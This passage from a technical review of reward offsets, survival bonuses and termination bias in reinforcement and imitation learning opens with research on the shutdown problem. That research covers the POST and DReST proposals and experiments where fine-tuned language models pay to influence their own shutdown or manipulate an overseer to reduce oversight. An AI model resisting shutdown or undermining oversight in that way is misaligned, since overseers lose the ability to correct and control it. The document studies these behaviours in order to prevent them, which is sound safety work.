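A constant somewhere between the two extremes could make an agent indifferent between continuing and ending, but only in one particular situation. A slight change in its prospects would make it prefer one or the other. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more generally that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so means giving up something they value. One condition is that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

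In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

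If an agent's preferences only compare trajectories of the same length, adding c to every reward can't change them, because it adds the same amount to the return of each trajectory being compared. A single scale of returns can't represent these preferences, because it would also rank trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can choose at random between a short and a long trajectory without also resisting shutdown at random. Agents in the real world, they point out, usually choose between gambles over many possible lengths rather than between certain outcomes, and resisting shutdown usually takes effort or resources. Someone who is content to decide by coin toss has no reason to spend effort biasing the coin. From POST and further assumptions of this kind, Thornley derives *neutrality*, which means that the agent never spends effort or resources to make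 one length more likely than another.

In one test prompt from the later experiments, a language model has to draft a speech, with a 60% chance of shutdown at an early time and a 40% chance at a later time. The draft would score 4 at the early time and 9 at the later one, for an expected score of 6. The model can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the effort would lower the scores to 3 and 8. Intervening would still raise the expected score to 6.5, so a model that maximized expected score would do it. A neutral model wouldn't, because intervening lowers the score at both shutdown times.

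### The DReST reward

To train agents toward POST, Thornley and colleagues use a rule called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task in a series of short runs, without any memory of earlier runs. In their experiments, it moves through a grid and collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, a coin of value v earns

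λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs that had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m gives the best run of each length the same total before the discount. The factor with λ then makes the reward smaller for lengths the agent has chosen often.

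Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and both earlier runs were long. In the third run, (i − 1)/k = 1, so a perfect long run earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a series of at least two runs does this. Adding a constant c to each step's reward after this calculation would bring the length incentive back.

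### Experiments

The experiments measure *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. The entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward in a single grid, using a simple algorithm that stores its policy as a table. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs.

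| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The ordinary networks were more useful on the grids they had trained on, but the DReST networks did better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

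They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and gave it 100 prompts in which it could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer and so reducing oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. In an updated account, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 prompts like the one about the speech. Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.62 before this training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. These models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so the training carried over to a new kind of choice, although a fully neutral model would never pay.

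The Llama result is harder to interpret. After training, Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so carried no penalty or improved the score at every possible length, so it may have learned to avoid such options in general. Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts. The team compared both models only with their versions before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the change another kind of fine-tuning would have produced. The models also chose from lists of described options rather than operating a real shutdown mechanism.

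### Objections to neutrality

DReST requires m, the best possible total for each length, which nobody will know exactly in a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues tested how much an exact m matters by leaving out the division by m in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough to keep the choice random, but an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still pick one length about 89% of the time. They argue that even this agent would have no reason to give anything up to bias its choice further.

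Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality can reduce performance by an unlimited amount. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

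Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximized its total coins would have to prefer the longer game and might resist shutdown. An agent that can't affect the length of its task loses nothing by being neutral. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful more generally, because they act like agents that are certain they can't influence when they will be shut down, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

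Thorstad also doubts that the problem calls for a solution with such drawbacks. The theorem he examines leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to shut down. Such a request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, so an agent that cares about human preferences may then prefer to stop. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents that have learned the wrong preferences, so it helps only if it is easier to instill than the right preferences. They expect it is, because the rule is simple and a training program can measure trajectory length exactly, but they haven't yet compared the two in situations unlike those in training.

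## Survival bonuses and step penalties in control tasks

Designers often add a constant to the reward to make the agent finish sooner or last longer. A *step penalty* subtracts a fixed amount at every step to encourage the agent to reach a goal quickly. A *survival bonus*, or alive bonus, adds a fixed amount for every step on which a simulated robot hasn't fallen. Both change the value of continuing relative to terminating, after which the reward is zero, and a badly chosen constant can ruin the learned behavior.

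### How a step penalty changes the best route

In an invented grid, an agent starts one step from a pit. Entering a pit gives −1, reaching the goal gives 1, and either ends the episode. A short route reaches the goal in four steps, but on the last step the agent has a 10% chance of slipping into another pit instead. A long route takes eight steps and is safe. If every step also earns r and there is no discounting, the expected returns are r − 1 for the nearby pit, 0.8 + 4r for the short route and 1 + 8r for the long one.

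| Reward per step, r | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | Step into the nearby pit at once |
| Between −0.6 and −0.05 | Take the short, risky route |
| Between −0.05 and 0 | Take the long, safe route |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

A designer who sets the per-step reward r to −0.1 only to discourage delay also makes a 10% risk of falling into the pit worth taking. All of these effects come from changing the objective the agent optimizes.

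A step penalty also needs a suitable outcome for failure. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) train an agent to guide searches, such as finding the best position for an antenna. At each step, the agent either runs a slow simulator, for a reward of −1, or uses a fast approximation, for a reward of 0. With these rewards alone, it could get the highest possible return, 0, without ever running the simulator or solving the problem.

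Bakker and colleagues therefore add a penalty for failure that shrinks with each run the agent has used. Suppose the agent may run the simulator 50 times. If it succeeds after 12 runs, its return is −12. If it reaches the time limit after 8 runs, it loses another 43, and if it uses all 50 runs without success, it loses another 1. Both failures total −51, which is lower than the return of any successful episode.

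With a reward of −1 per step, a reliable policy can have a lower return than an unreliable one. A policy that always succeeds after 45 steps has a return of −45. One that succeeds after 10 steps in 90% of episodes, and fails with a return of −51 in the rest, averages −14.1.

### Costs and early termination

Many locomotion tasks end the episode when the robot falls, so that training doesn't waste time on a robot lying on the ground. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can backfire when the rewards are costs. The paper uses a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the motor's torque is θ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so the average cost can be plotted against θ. The cost of each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque.

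The best θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back toward upright. Without early termination, the plot also has a *false optimum* (better than nearby values but worse than the best θ) near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor applies no torque. Ending the episode when the angle exceeds 2 radians, about 115 degrees, removes this false optimum because the episode ends before the pendulum can hang down. But it creates a new one at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, which ends the episode and stops further penalties.

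The new false optimum is a learning effect. A search over all values of θ would still find −0.1, but a method that only makes small improvements can get stuck at 0.5. A survival bonus reduces this risk. If J(θ) is the expected return without the bonus and L(θ) the expected discounted length, a bonus of c changes the slope that such a method follows from J′(θ) to

J′(θ) + c·L′(θ).

At a false optimum, the derivative of expected return without the bonus, J′(θ), is zero. A small per-step bonus therefore shifts the peak slightly toward longer episodes, and a large enough one removes it. If the bonus is too large, it outweighs the original reward, and training may settle on any behavior that keeps the episode going.

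Hämäläinen and colleagues found that a penalty on the terminal step also helps, but they suggest non-negative rewards as a default because these require no tuning of a bonus or penalty. They replace each squared cost x² with the reward e^(−x²), which lies between 0 and 1. This also changes the shape of the reward, since a very large error now lowers it only slightly more than a fairly large one does. The replacement also slowed optimization in their pendulum tests.

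### Survival bonuses for walking robots

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the survival bonus for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The other reward terms favor moving forward and penalize effort, collisions and joints near their limits. They trained agents with TD3, a standard algorithm, using bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, and averaged ten runs for each value. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make them comparable.

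The default bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. Without a bonus, the robot had trouble discovering a basic walking gait, and by the end of training it fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

Standing still probably wasn't the best policy even with a bonus of 5. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a standing robot can earn about 5,000. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues trained agents on Walker2D with the default reward, and their average return was about 2,459. If those agents stayed up for T steps on average, raising the bonus from 1 to 5 would increase their return to 2,459 + 4T, which is more than a robot earns by standing still if T is above about 635. Removing the bonus would lower their return by at most 1,000, so they would still earn at least 1,459, presumably far more than a robot earns from a single forward fall.

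Reda and colleagues likewise describe both failures as local optima, which attributes them to the learning process. Their agent also learned to stand still when it controlled target joint angles instead of torques, because a constant set of targets is enough to hold a standing pose. They addressed this without changing the reward, by training the agent from a wider range of starting poses until it could walk and then returning to the usual ones. This remedy would make little sense if standing still were the best policy. They also cite two 2018 papers, one by Henderson et al. and one by Mania et al. on simple random search, as evidence that survival bonuses can trap certain kinds of algorithms in local optima.

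A large survival bonus can still affect the objective if walking faster makes a fall more likely. Suppose a fast gait earns 4 per step with a 1% chance of falling on each step, and a slow gait earns 1 per step with a 0.2% chance. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted episode length is about 50.3 steps for the fast gait and 83.5 for the slow one.

| Bonus per step | Return of the fast gait | Return of the slow gait |
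|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 83 |
| 1 | 251 | 167 |
| 5 | 452 | 501 |

The slow gait becomes better once the bonus exceeds about 3.5.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a similar tradeoff between speed and safety when they changed what happens after a fall. In the episodic version of their tasks, a fall ended the agent's rewards, while in the continuing version the agent received a penalty of 10, was reset to a starting position and continued to receive rewards.

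The resulting policies were each tested for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. With the SAC algorithm, a simulated humanoid trained on the episodic version needed 1.4 resets on average and earned 6.16 per step. One trained on the continuing version needed 163.5 resets but earned 8.01. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns about 6 per step loses roughly 600 in discounted future reward when a fall ends the episode, so it has much more reason to avoid falling than if a fall subtracts 10 from its reward. A survival bonus of c per step would add about 100c to that loss.

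The penalty for falling can also affect how well an agent learns. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with TD3 went from 274.6 resets to 5.5, and its reward per step, excluding the reset penalty, rose from 6.21 to 7.78. The higher penalty couldn't have raised this figure for a perfect optimizer, because it could only move the optimizer away from the policy that maximizes the rest of the reward. TD3 evidently learned better with the larger penalty. PPO didn't, and its reward per step fell from 7.66 to 6.28.

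### Starting values and exploration

In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to raising the agent's initial value estimates by 100, which makes them more optimistic, while adding 1 makes them more pessimistic by the same amount.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* shows the benefit of optimism in a grid where the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. Without a shift, actions that have produced no reward keep the same estimated value as untried ones, so the agent reaches the corner only by chance. A negative shift made learning much faster.

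The shift also beat *count-based exploration*, which gives extra reward for rarely visited states. An agent has to visit a new state before it can receive this bonus, whereas optimistic estimates make an action attractive before the agent has tried it. The negative shift doesn't change the best policy here even if the episode ends at the corner, because discounting already favors the shortest route and a step penalty does too.

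The same paper applies the idea to Random Network Distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where one neural network predicts another's output poorly. This method didn't suit algorithms that choose actions by their estimated values until the experimenters also shifted the rewards downward. The extra reward is never negative, so without the downward shift it probably acts partly like a positive shift and makes the first actions the agent tries look too good.

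### Learning from a fixed dataset

Pessimism is more useful in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. If it overestimates an action that isn't in the recordings, it can't discover the mistake. A positive shift raises the estimates for recorded actions, while those for unseen actions may stay near their starting values, so the agent tends to choose actions it has seen. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, this improved existing offline algorithms. The method relies on the neural network not also raising its estimates for unseen actions, which the shift itself doesn't guarantee.

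Pessimism about unseen actions can even make up for wrong rewards, which some researchers call a *survival instinct*. Suppose a dataset contains good walks of 1,000 steps and clumsy ones that end when the robot falls after 50 steps. By mistake, every recorded reward is zero. The learner assigns a value of −100 to anything outside the dataset, and γ is 0.99. Imitating the good walks is then worth −100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about −0.004, and imitating the clumsy ones is worth −100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −60.5. The learner picks the good walks because they keep it within the dataset for longer, although the rewards contain no information about walking.

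The preference for good walks persists under some misleading rewards. If every recorded step gives −0.1, the good walks have a total reward of about −10 and the clumsy ones about −64.

However, the agent has to treat the end of a clumsy walk as missing data. If the recordings mark each fall as a termination, with a value of zero afterwards, the clumsy walks are worth only about −4 and the agent learns to fall. Recordings of good behavior must also be longer than recordings of bad behavior. In a task where success ends the episode, such as reaching an exit, the longest recordings may be the failures, and the same pessimism would lead the agent to favor them.

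### Large offsets in continuing tasks

In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward can't change which policy is best, so it can only do harm by affecting learning. Naik and colleagues studied a task of this kind, in which an agent controls access to a set of servers. Jobs arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent earns a reward proportional to the priority of each job it accepts and nothing for jobs it rejects. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a version that uses reward centering. The table gives typical magnitudes of the highest estimated action values near the end of training. Without centering, these should be close to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the table also gives the average reward calculated from them.

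| γ | Value without centering | Implied average reward per step | Value with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 2.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 1.4 | 0.51 |

The drop in the implied average at a discount factor of 0.999 suggests that the estimates there were still far below their true level when training stopped. Performance also got worse at discount factors close to 1 unless the agent used centering.

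Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward and subtracted the constant again when measuring performance. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, while centered Q-learning behaved much the same with all five. They saw the same pattern in a game where the agent gets +1 for each falling fruit it catches and −1 for each it drops. Subtracting 2 from every reward considerably changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning but did not affect the centered version.

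Wan and colleagues tested a much larger shift on more difficult tasks. They trained four widely used algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of algorithm and task, and then repeated the training with 100 added to every reward. After subtracting the added 100, they measured how much of each algorithm's advantage over random actions had disappeared. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, although some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. In 13 combinations, the agent ended up worse than one that acts at random.

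Their tasks included a continuing version of Walker2D, in which the agent keeps earning rewards after a fall. The shift therefore left the best policy unchanged, but the four algorithms still lost between 44% and 69% of their advantage. In the usual version of Walker2D, where a fall ends the episode, the same shift could also have changed the best policy.

Subtracting 100 from the reward did about as much harm as adding it. This fits better with the explanation that a large offset common to all states hides the small differences between them. If optimism and pessimism were the main cause, the two shifts should have had opposite effects on exploration.

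Centering made the algorithms insensitive to such offsets. It also helped when no constant was added, because the average reward in most tasks isn't zero. The average improvement was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC figure is misleading because a single swimming task improved by 2,273%, and without that task the average is about 7%. Naik and colleagues had found that, with centering, long horizons (discount factors close to 1) caused no lasting loss of performance. In these larger tasks some loss remained, though much less than without centering.

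### Centering in tasks that end

Plain centering can remove the differences in return between policies in an episodic task. Naik and colleagues point out that in a grid with a reward of −1 per step, the average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero and every policy equally good. De Asis and colleagues avoid this with the terminal correction, which let them test whether centering still speeds up learning.

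De Asis and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with the start and the exit in opposite corners and γ = 0.9. In one version, each step gave a reward of −1. In the other, the only reward was 1 at the exit. Over 100 runs, centering helped a great deal in the first version and made little difference in the second. They had predicted this because the true values vary more from state to state in the first version. Along the shortest route, the values range from −1 to about −8.5 in the first version and from 1 to about 0.17 in the second.

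But the wider range can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions differ only in scale and zero point. If a designer applies the terminal correction to the first version with c = 1, ordinary steps earn 0 and the last step earns −1 + 10 = 9, which is the second version with a reward nine times as large. This scaling makes no difference to an agent that stores its estimates in a table and starts them at zero, since it only compares the estimates with one another.

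The different results must therefore come from the zero point. Estimates that start at zero are above all the true values in the first version, which encourages exploration, and below them in the second. Both methods did learn more slowly in the second version. De Asis and colleagues suspect that exploration was the bottleneck there, which would leave little for centering to improve.

They then tested centering with neural networks, in 30 runs per task. It improved learning in four of five simplified Atari games and made little difference in the fifth, Breakout. Among five simulated robots, it helped considerably with Ant and HalfCheetah, the two with the largest returns, and did not hurt learning on the other three. They also modified a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target so that every step carried a penalty of 1, and centering clearly improved learning there too.

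The comparison somewhat favors centering because the method has an additional setting, the rate at which the estimated offset changes, and De Asis and colleagues reported results for the best value they tried. Setting this rate to zero would give the ordinary algorithm, so centering with a well-tuned rate should rarely do worse.

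## Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

A designer who adds a constant to a hand-written reward chooses whether it is a survival bonus or a step penalty. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward, and a formula can introduce such a bonus or penalty even though nobody chose the formula for its effect on episode length.

The simplest method, *behavioral cloning*, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its errors build up over an episode because each mistake takes the agent into states that the recordings cover less well. *Adversarial imitation learning* instead has the agent act in the environment and trains its policy against a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's. For each state s and action a, the discriminator estimates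 the probability D(s, a) that the step came from the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy using a reward computed from D, and the cycle repeats. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't tell the two apart and D is 0.5 everywhere. The best-known adversarial method is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

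### Three rewards from one discriminator

Researchers commonly use one of three formulas to turn D into a reward. The table gives their values with natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three rise with D, so each gives more reward to steps that resemble the expert's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that if all episodes have the same length, maximizing any of them brings the agent's behavior closer to the expert's, with a different measure of distance for each. When episodes vary in length, the sign of the reward also affects behavior. The positive reward increases the agent's return at every step before termination,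 however poor the imitation, while the negative reward decreases it at every step, however good the imitation.

The bias remains even after perfect imitation. When D is 0.5 everywhere, the two-signed reward is 0 on every step, the positive reward is 0.69 and the negative reward is −0.69, so the three differ only by a constant. An agent that already copies the expert exactly could still raise its return by prolonging episodes under the positive reward, or by ending them early under the negative one.

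### A loop that beats the expert's route

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two sets of data. Half of the expert's steps lead from 1 to 2, and so do half of the looping agent's, so D is 0.5 for that step. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 for the step from 2 to 1. Under the positive reward, these three steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

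expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as about 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so the loop has the higher return in either base. The expert's route would have the higher return only if γ were below about 0.73.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't solve the problem. However many laps the agent makes, half of its steps still lead from 1 to 2, so each lap still earns 0.693. The reward for the step to the goal rises as that step becomes rarer in the agent's data. But at γ = 0.99, that reward would have to exceed 34.5 for finishing to be worth more than another lap, and reaching that level would take roughly 10¹⁵ laps.

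The negative reward log D prevents this loop because it is very negative for a step the expert never takes. This reward fails when an agent can end the episode without doing the task, for example by falling over.

### Learning from an untrained discriminator

If the sign of the reward can drive behavior, an agent might do well on some tasks without imitating an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved with demonstrations. Hopper's own reward includes a survival bonus of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that only stayed upright would score about the same.

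The same positive reward failed in two simulated tasks that called for speed. In one, a Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible. In the other, it had to push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks by steering the arm in virtual reality. Even with 600 demonstrations, an agent trained on this reward completely failed to recover the expert's behavior.

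### A learned reward for the absorbing state

All of these failures depend on the assumption that everything after termination is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues remove this assumption by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows termination. Their program adds a step in the absorbing state to the end of each terminated expert and agent episode. It marks that state with an extra input set to one and sets the other inputs to zero. The discriminator then assigns the state a reward, and the episode's return includes that reward for all the imagined steps after termination.

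In the three-state example, both agents finish in the same absorbing state. Suppose the discriminator can't tell their imagined steps apart, so that each earns 0.693. An endless stream of these rewards is worth 0.693/(1 − 0.99) = 69.3. The expert starts to collect it after two steps and the looping agent after four:

expert: 1.78 + 0.99² × 69.3 = 69.7

loop: 2.44 + 0.99⁴ × 69.3 = 69.0.

The direct route is now better. The remedy works because it makes an episodic task never end, so adding a constant to every reward can't change the ranking of policies. For example, an untrained discriminator with D fixed at 0.5 would give every policy the same return.

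The best evidence for this explanation comes from Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and lasted longer when the agent behaved better. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the others when the program left out the absorbing state. Including the absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from the survival bonus. The shape of the reward still mattered after this correction. The two-signed reward did best with demonstrations from a trained agent, and the positive reward did best with demonstrations from people.

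Researchers disagree about how to calculate the value of the imagined steps. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried adding the discounted sum of their rewards directly to the last reward, much like the terminal correction for a constant shift, and found this much less stable than learning the value by bootstrapping. *RAPID* (2025), a method for training drones to fly fast using a camera, reports that bootstrapping through absorbing states is often unstable when many flights end at a goal or in a collision.

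Treating the absorbing state, which follows termination, as worth zero also affects methods that learn Q-values from demonstrations without a separate reward network. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) show that one popular method, IQ-Learn, in practice amounts to giving the expert's steps one fixed reward and the agent's steps a lower one, for example 1 and −1. A related method, SQIL, uses 1 and 0. Halving IQ-Learn's rewards and adding 0.5 gives SQIL's, so apart from scale, SQIL's rewards include a survival bonus of 0.5 per step. Al-Hafez and colleagues stop treating the absorbing state as worth zero, and report that their method outperforms earlier ones, particularly in tasks with absorbing states.

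### Tasks with more than one ending

Setting all the ordinary inputs to zero prevents the discriminator from distinguishing one ending from another. This is harmless if an episode can end in only one way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) points out that many tasks can also end in failure, and proposes the two-signed reward, which it calls *neutral*, as a simpler remedy.

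The tests used five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. Apart from the time limit, these two tasks end only when the agent succeeds. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not it opened the red one first. In DistShift, the agent crosses a room, and the episode ends if it reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

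| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Under the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit, as survival bias predicts. Agents trained on a constant penalty solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations (third row), the mirror image of the Hopper result. In GoToDoor, agents trained on the negative reward ended their episodes sooner than those trained on the neutral reward but succeeded less often, which fits termination bias. Agents trained on the neutral reward took slightly longer because they completed the task.

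The evidence that neutral rewards outperform negative ones is weaker than the evidence that positive rewards fail. The gaps in the last three tasks are 4 to 12 percentage points, and Jena and colleagues trained only three agents per method and recorded 20 test episodes for each.

The three-state example offers a plausible explanation for their result with the learned absorbing reward. The imagined steps in that example were worth 69.3 and the real ones about 1 each, so an agent could accept a bad last step to reach the absorbing state in the wrong way. But some of the shortfall may come from Jena and colleagues' use of their own version of the method, which learns only from the agent's latest experience, while the original also reuses older experience.

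### Two-signed rewards early in training

Jena and colleagues support their proposal with an argument about an ideal discriminator. Suppose it pays R when the agent takes the expert's action. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between wrong and right actions. If wrong actions earn 0, as under a positive reward, the loop is worth

0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²),

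which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. If wrong actions earn −R, as under a neutral reward, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing. Ending the episode early by a wrong action is worse too, because the agent gives up a reward of R for a penalty of R. They conclude that neutral rewards overcome both biases.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported a problem with the same formula in AIRL, an earlier method. At the start of training, the agent behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator easily recognizes its steps, and most rewards are therefore negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

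The two claims are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Under the ideal discriminator, an agent that picks the expert's action with probability q earns an average of (2q − 1)R per step. A perfect imitator earns R per step and does best to follow the expert to the end, but a beginner with q = 0.2 loses 0.6R per step and gains by stopping. Jena and colleagues show that the expert's policy has the highest return, so the early negative bias affects learning without changing which policy is best. Expert episodes in their grids last only about ten steps, which may have let agents find good behavior before they settled on a quick exit. A robot learning to walk may be more likely to settle on falling, because walking takes much longer to learn.

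*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) provides evidence on such robots. The scores below are for GAIL with PPO, where 1 is the expert's level. A fall ends the episode in the first four tasks, while all episodes in the last two have the same length.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
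| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

All five rewards work about equally well when the agent can't influence episode length, but they differ greatly when it can. The two-signed reward fails almost as badly as the negative one on three of the four robots that can fall. But on BipedalWalker, the two-signed reward did very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3. Changing the algorithm doesn't change which policy has the highest return under a given reward, so this improvement also points to a learning effect. The negative reward failed on BipedalWalker with every algorithm Wang tried.

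Comparing the last two rows comes close to testing a constant shift. D lies between 0 and 1, while e^D lies between 1 and 2.72, so the e^D reward is at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. Wang suspects that this damages learning early in training. The result resembles the Walker2D experiment of Reda and colleagues, in which the robot learned to balance without walking when given a survival bonus of 5.

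Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think and that the opposite bias is more common. But the four tasks where the rewards gave different results all involve keeping a robot on its feet, and none resembles the Kuka tasks, where a positive reward failed.

The choice of tasks also limits what a more recent search for better formulas can show. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose 200 reward formulas and tested each by training an agent on a simplified Space Invaders. Writing x for log D − log(1 − D), the best formula was

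0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where sigmoid(x) = D.

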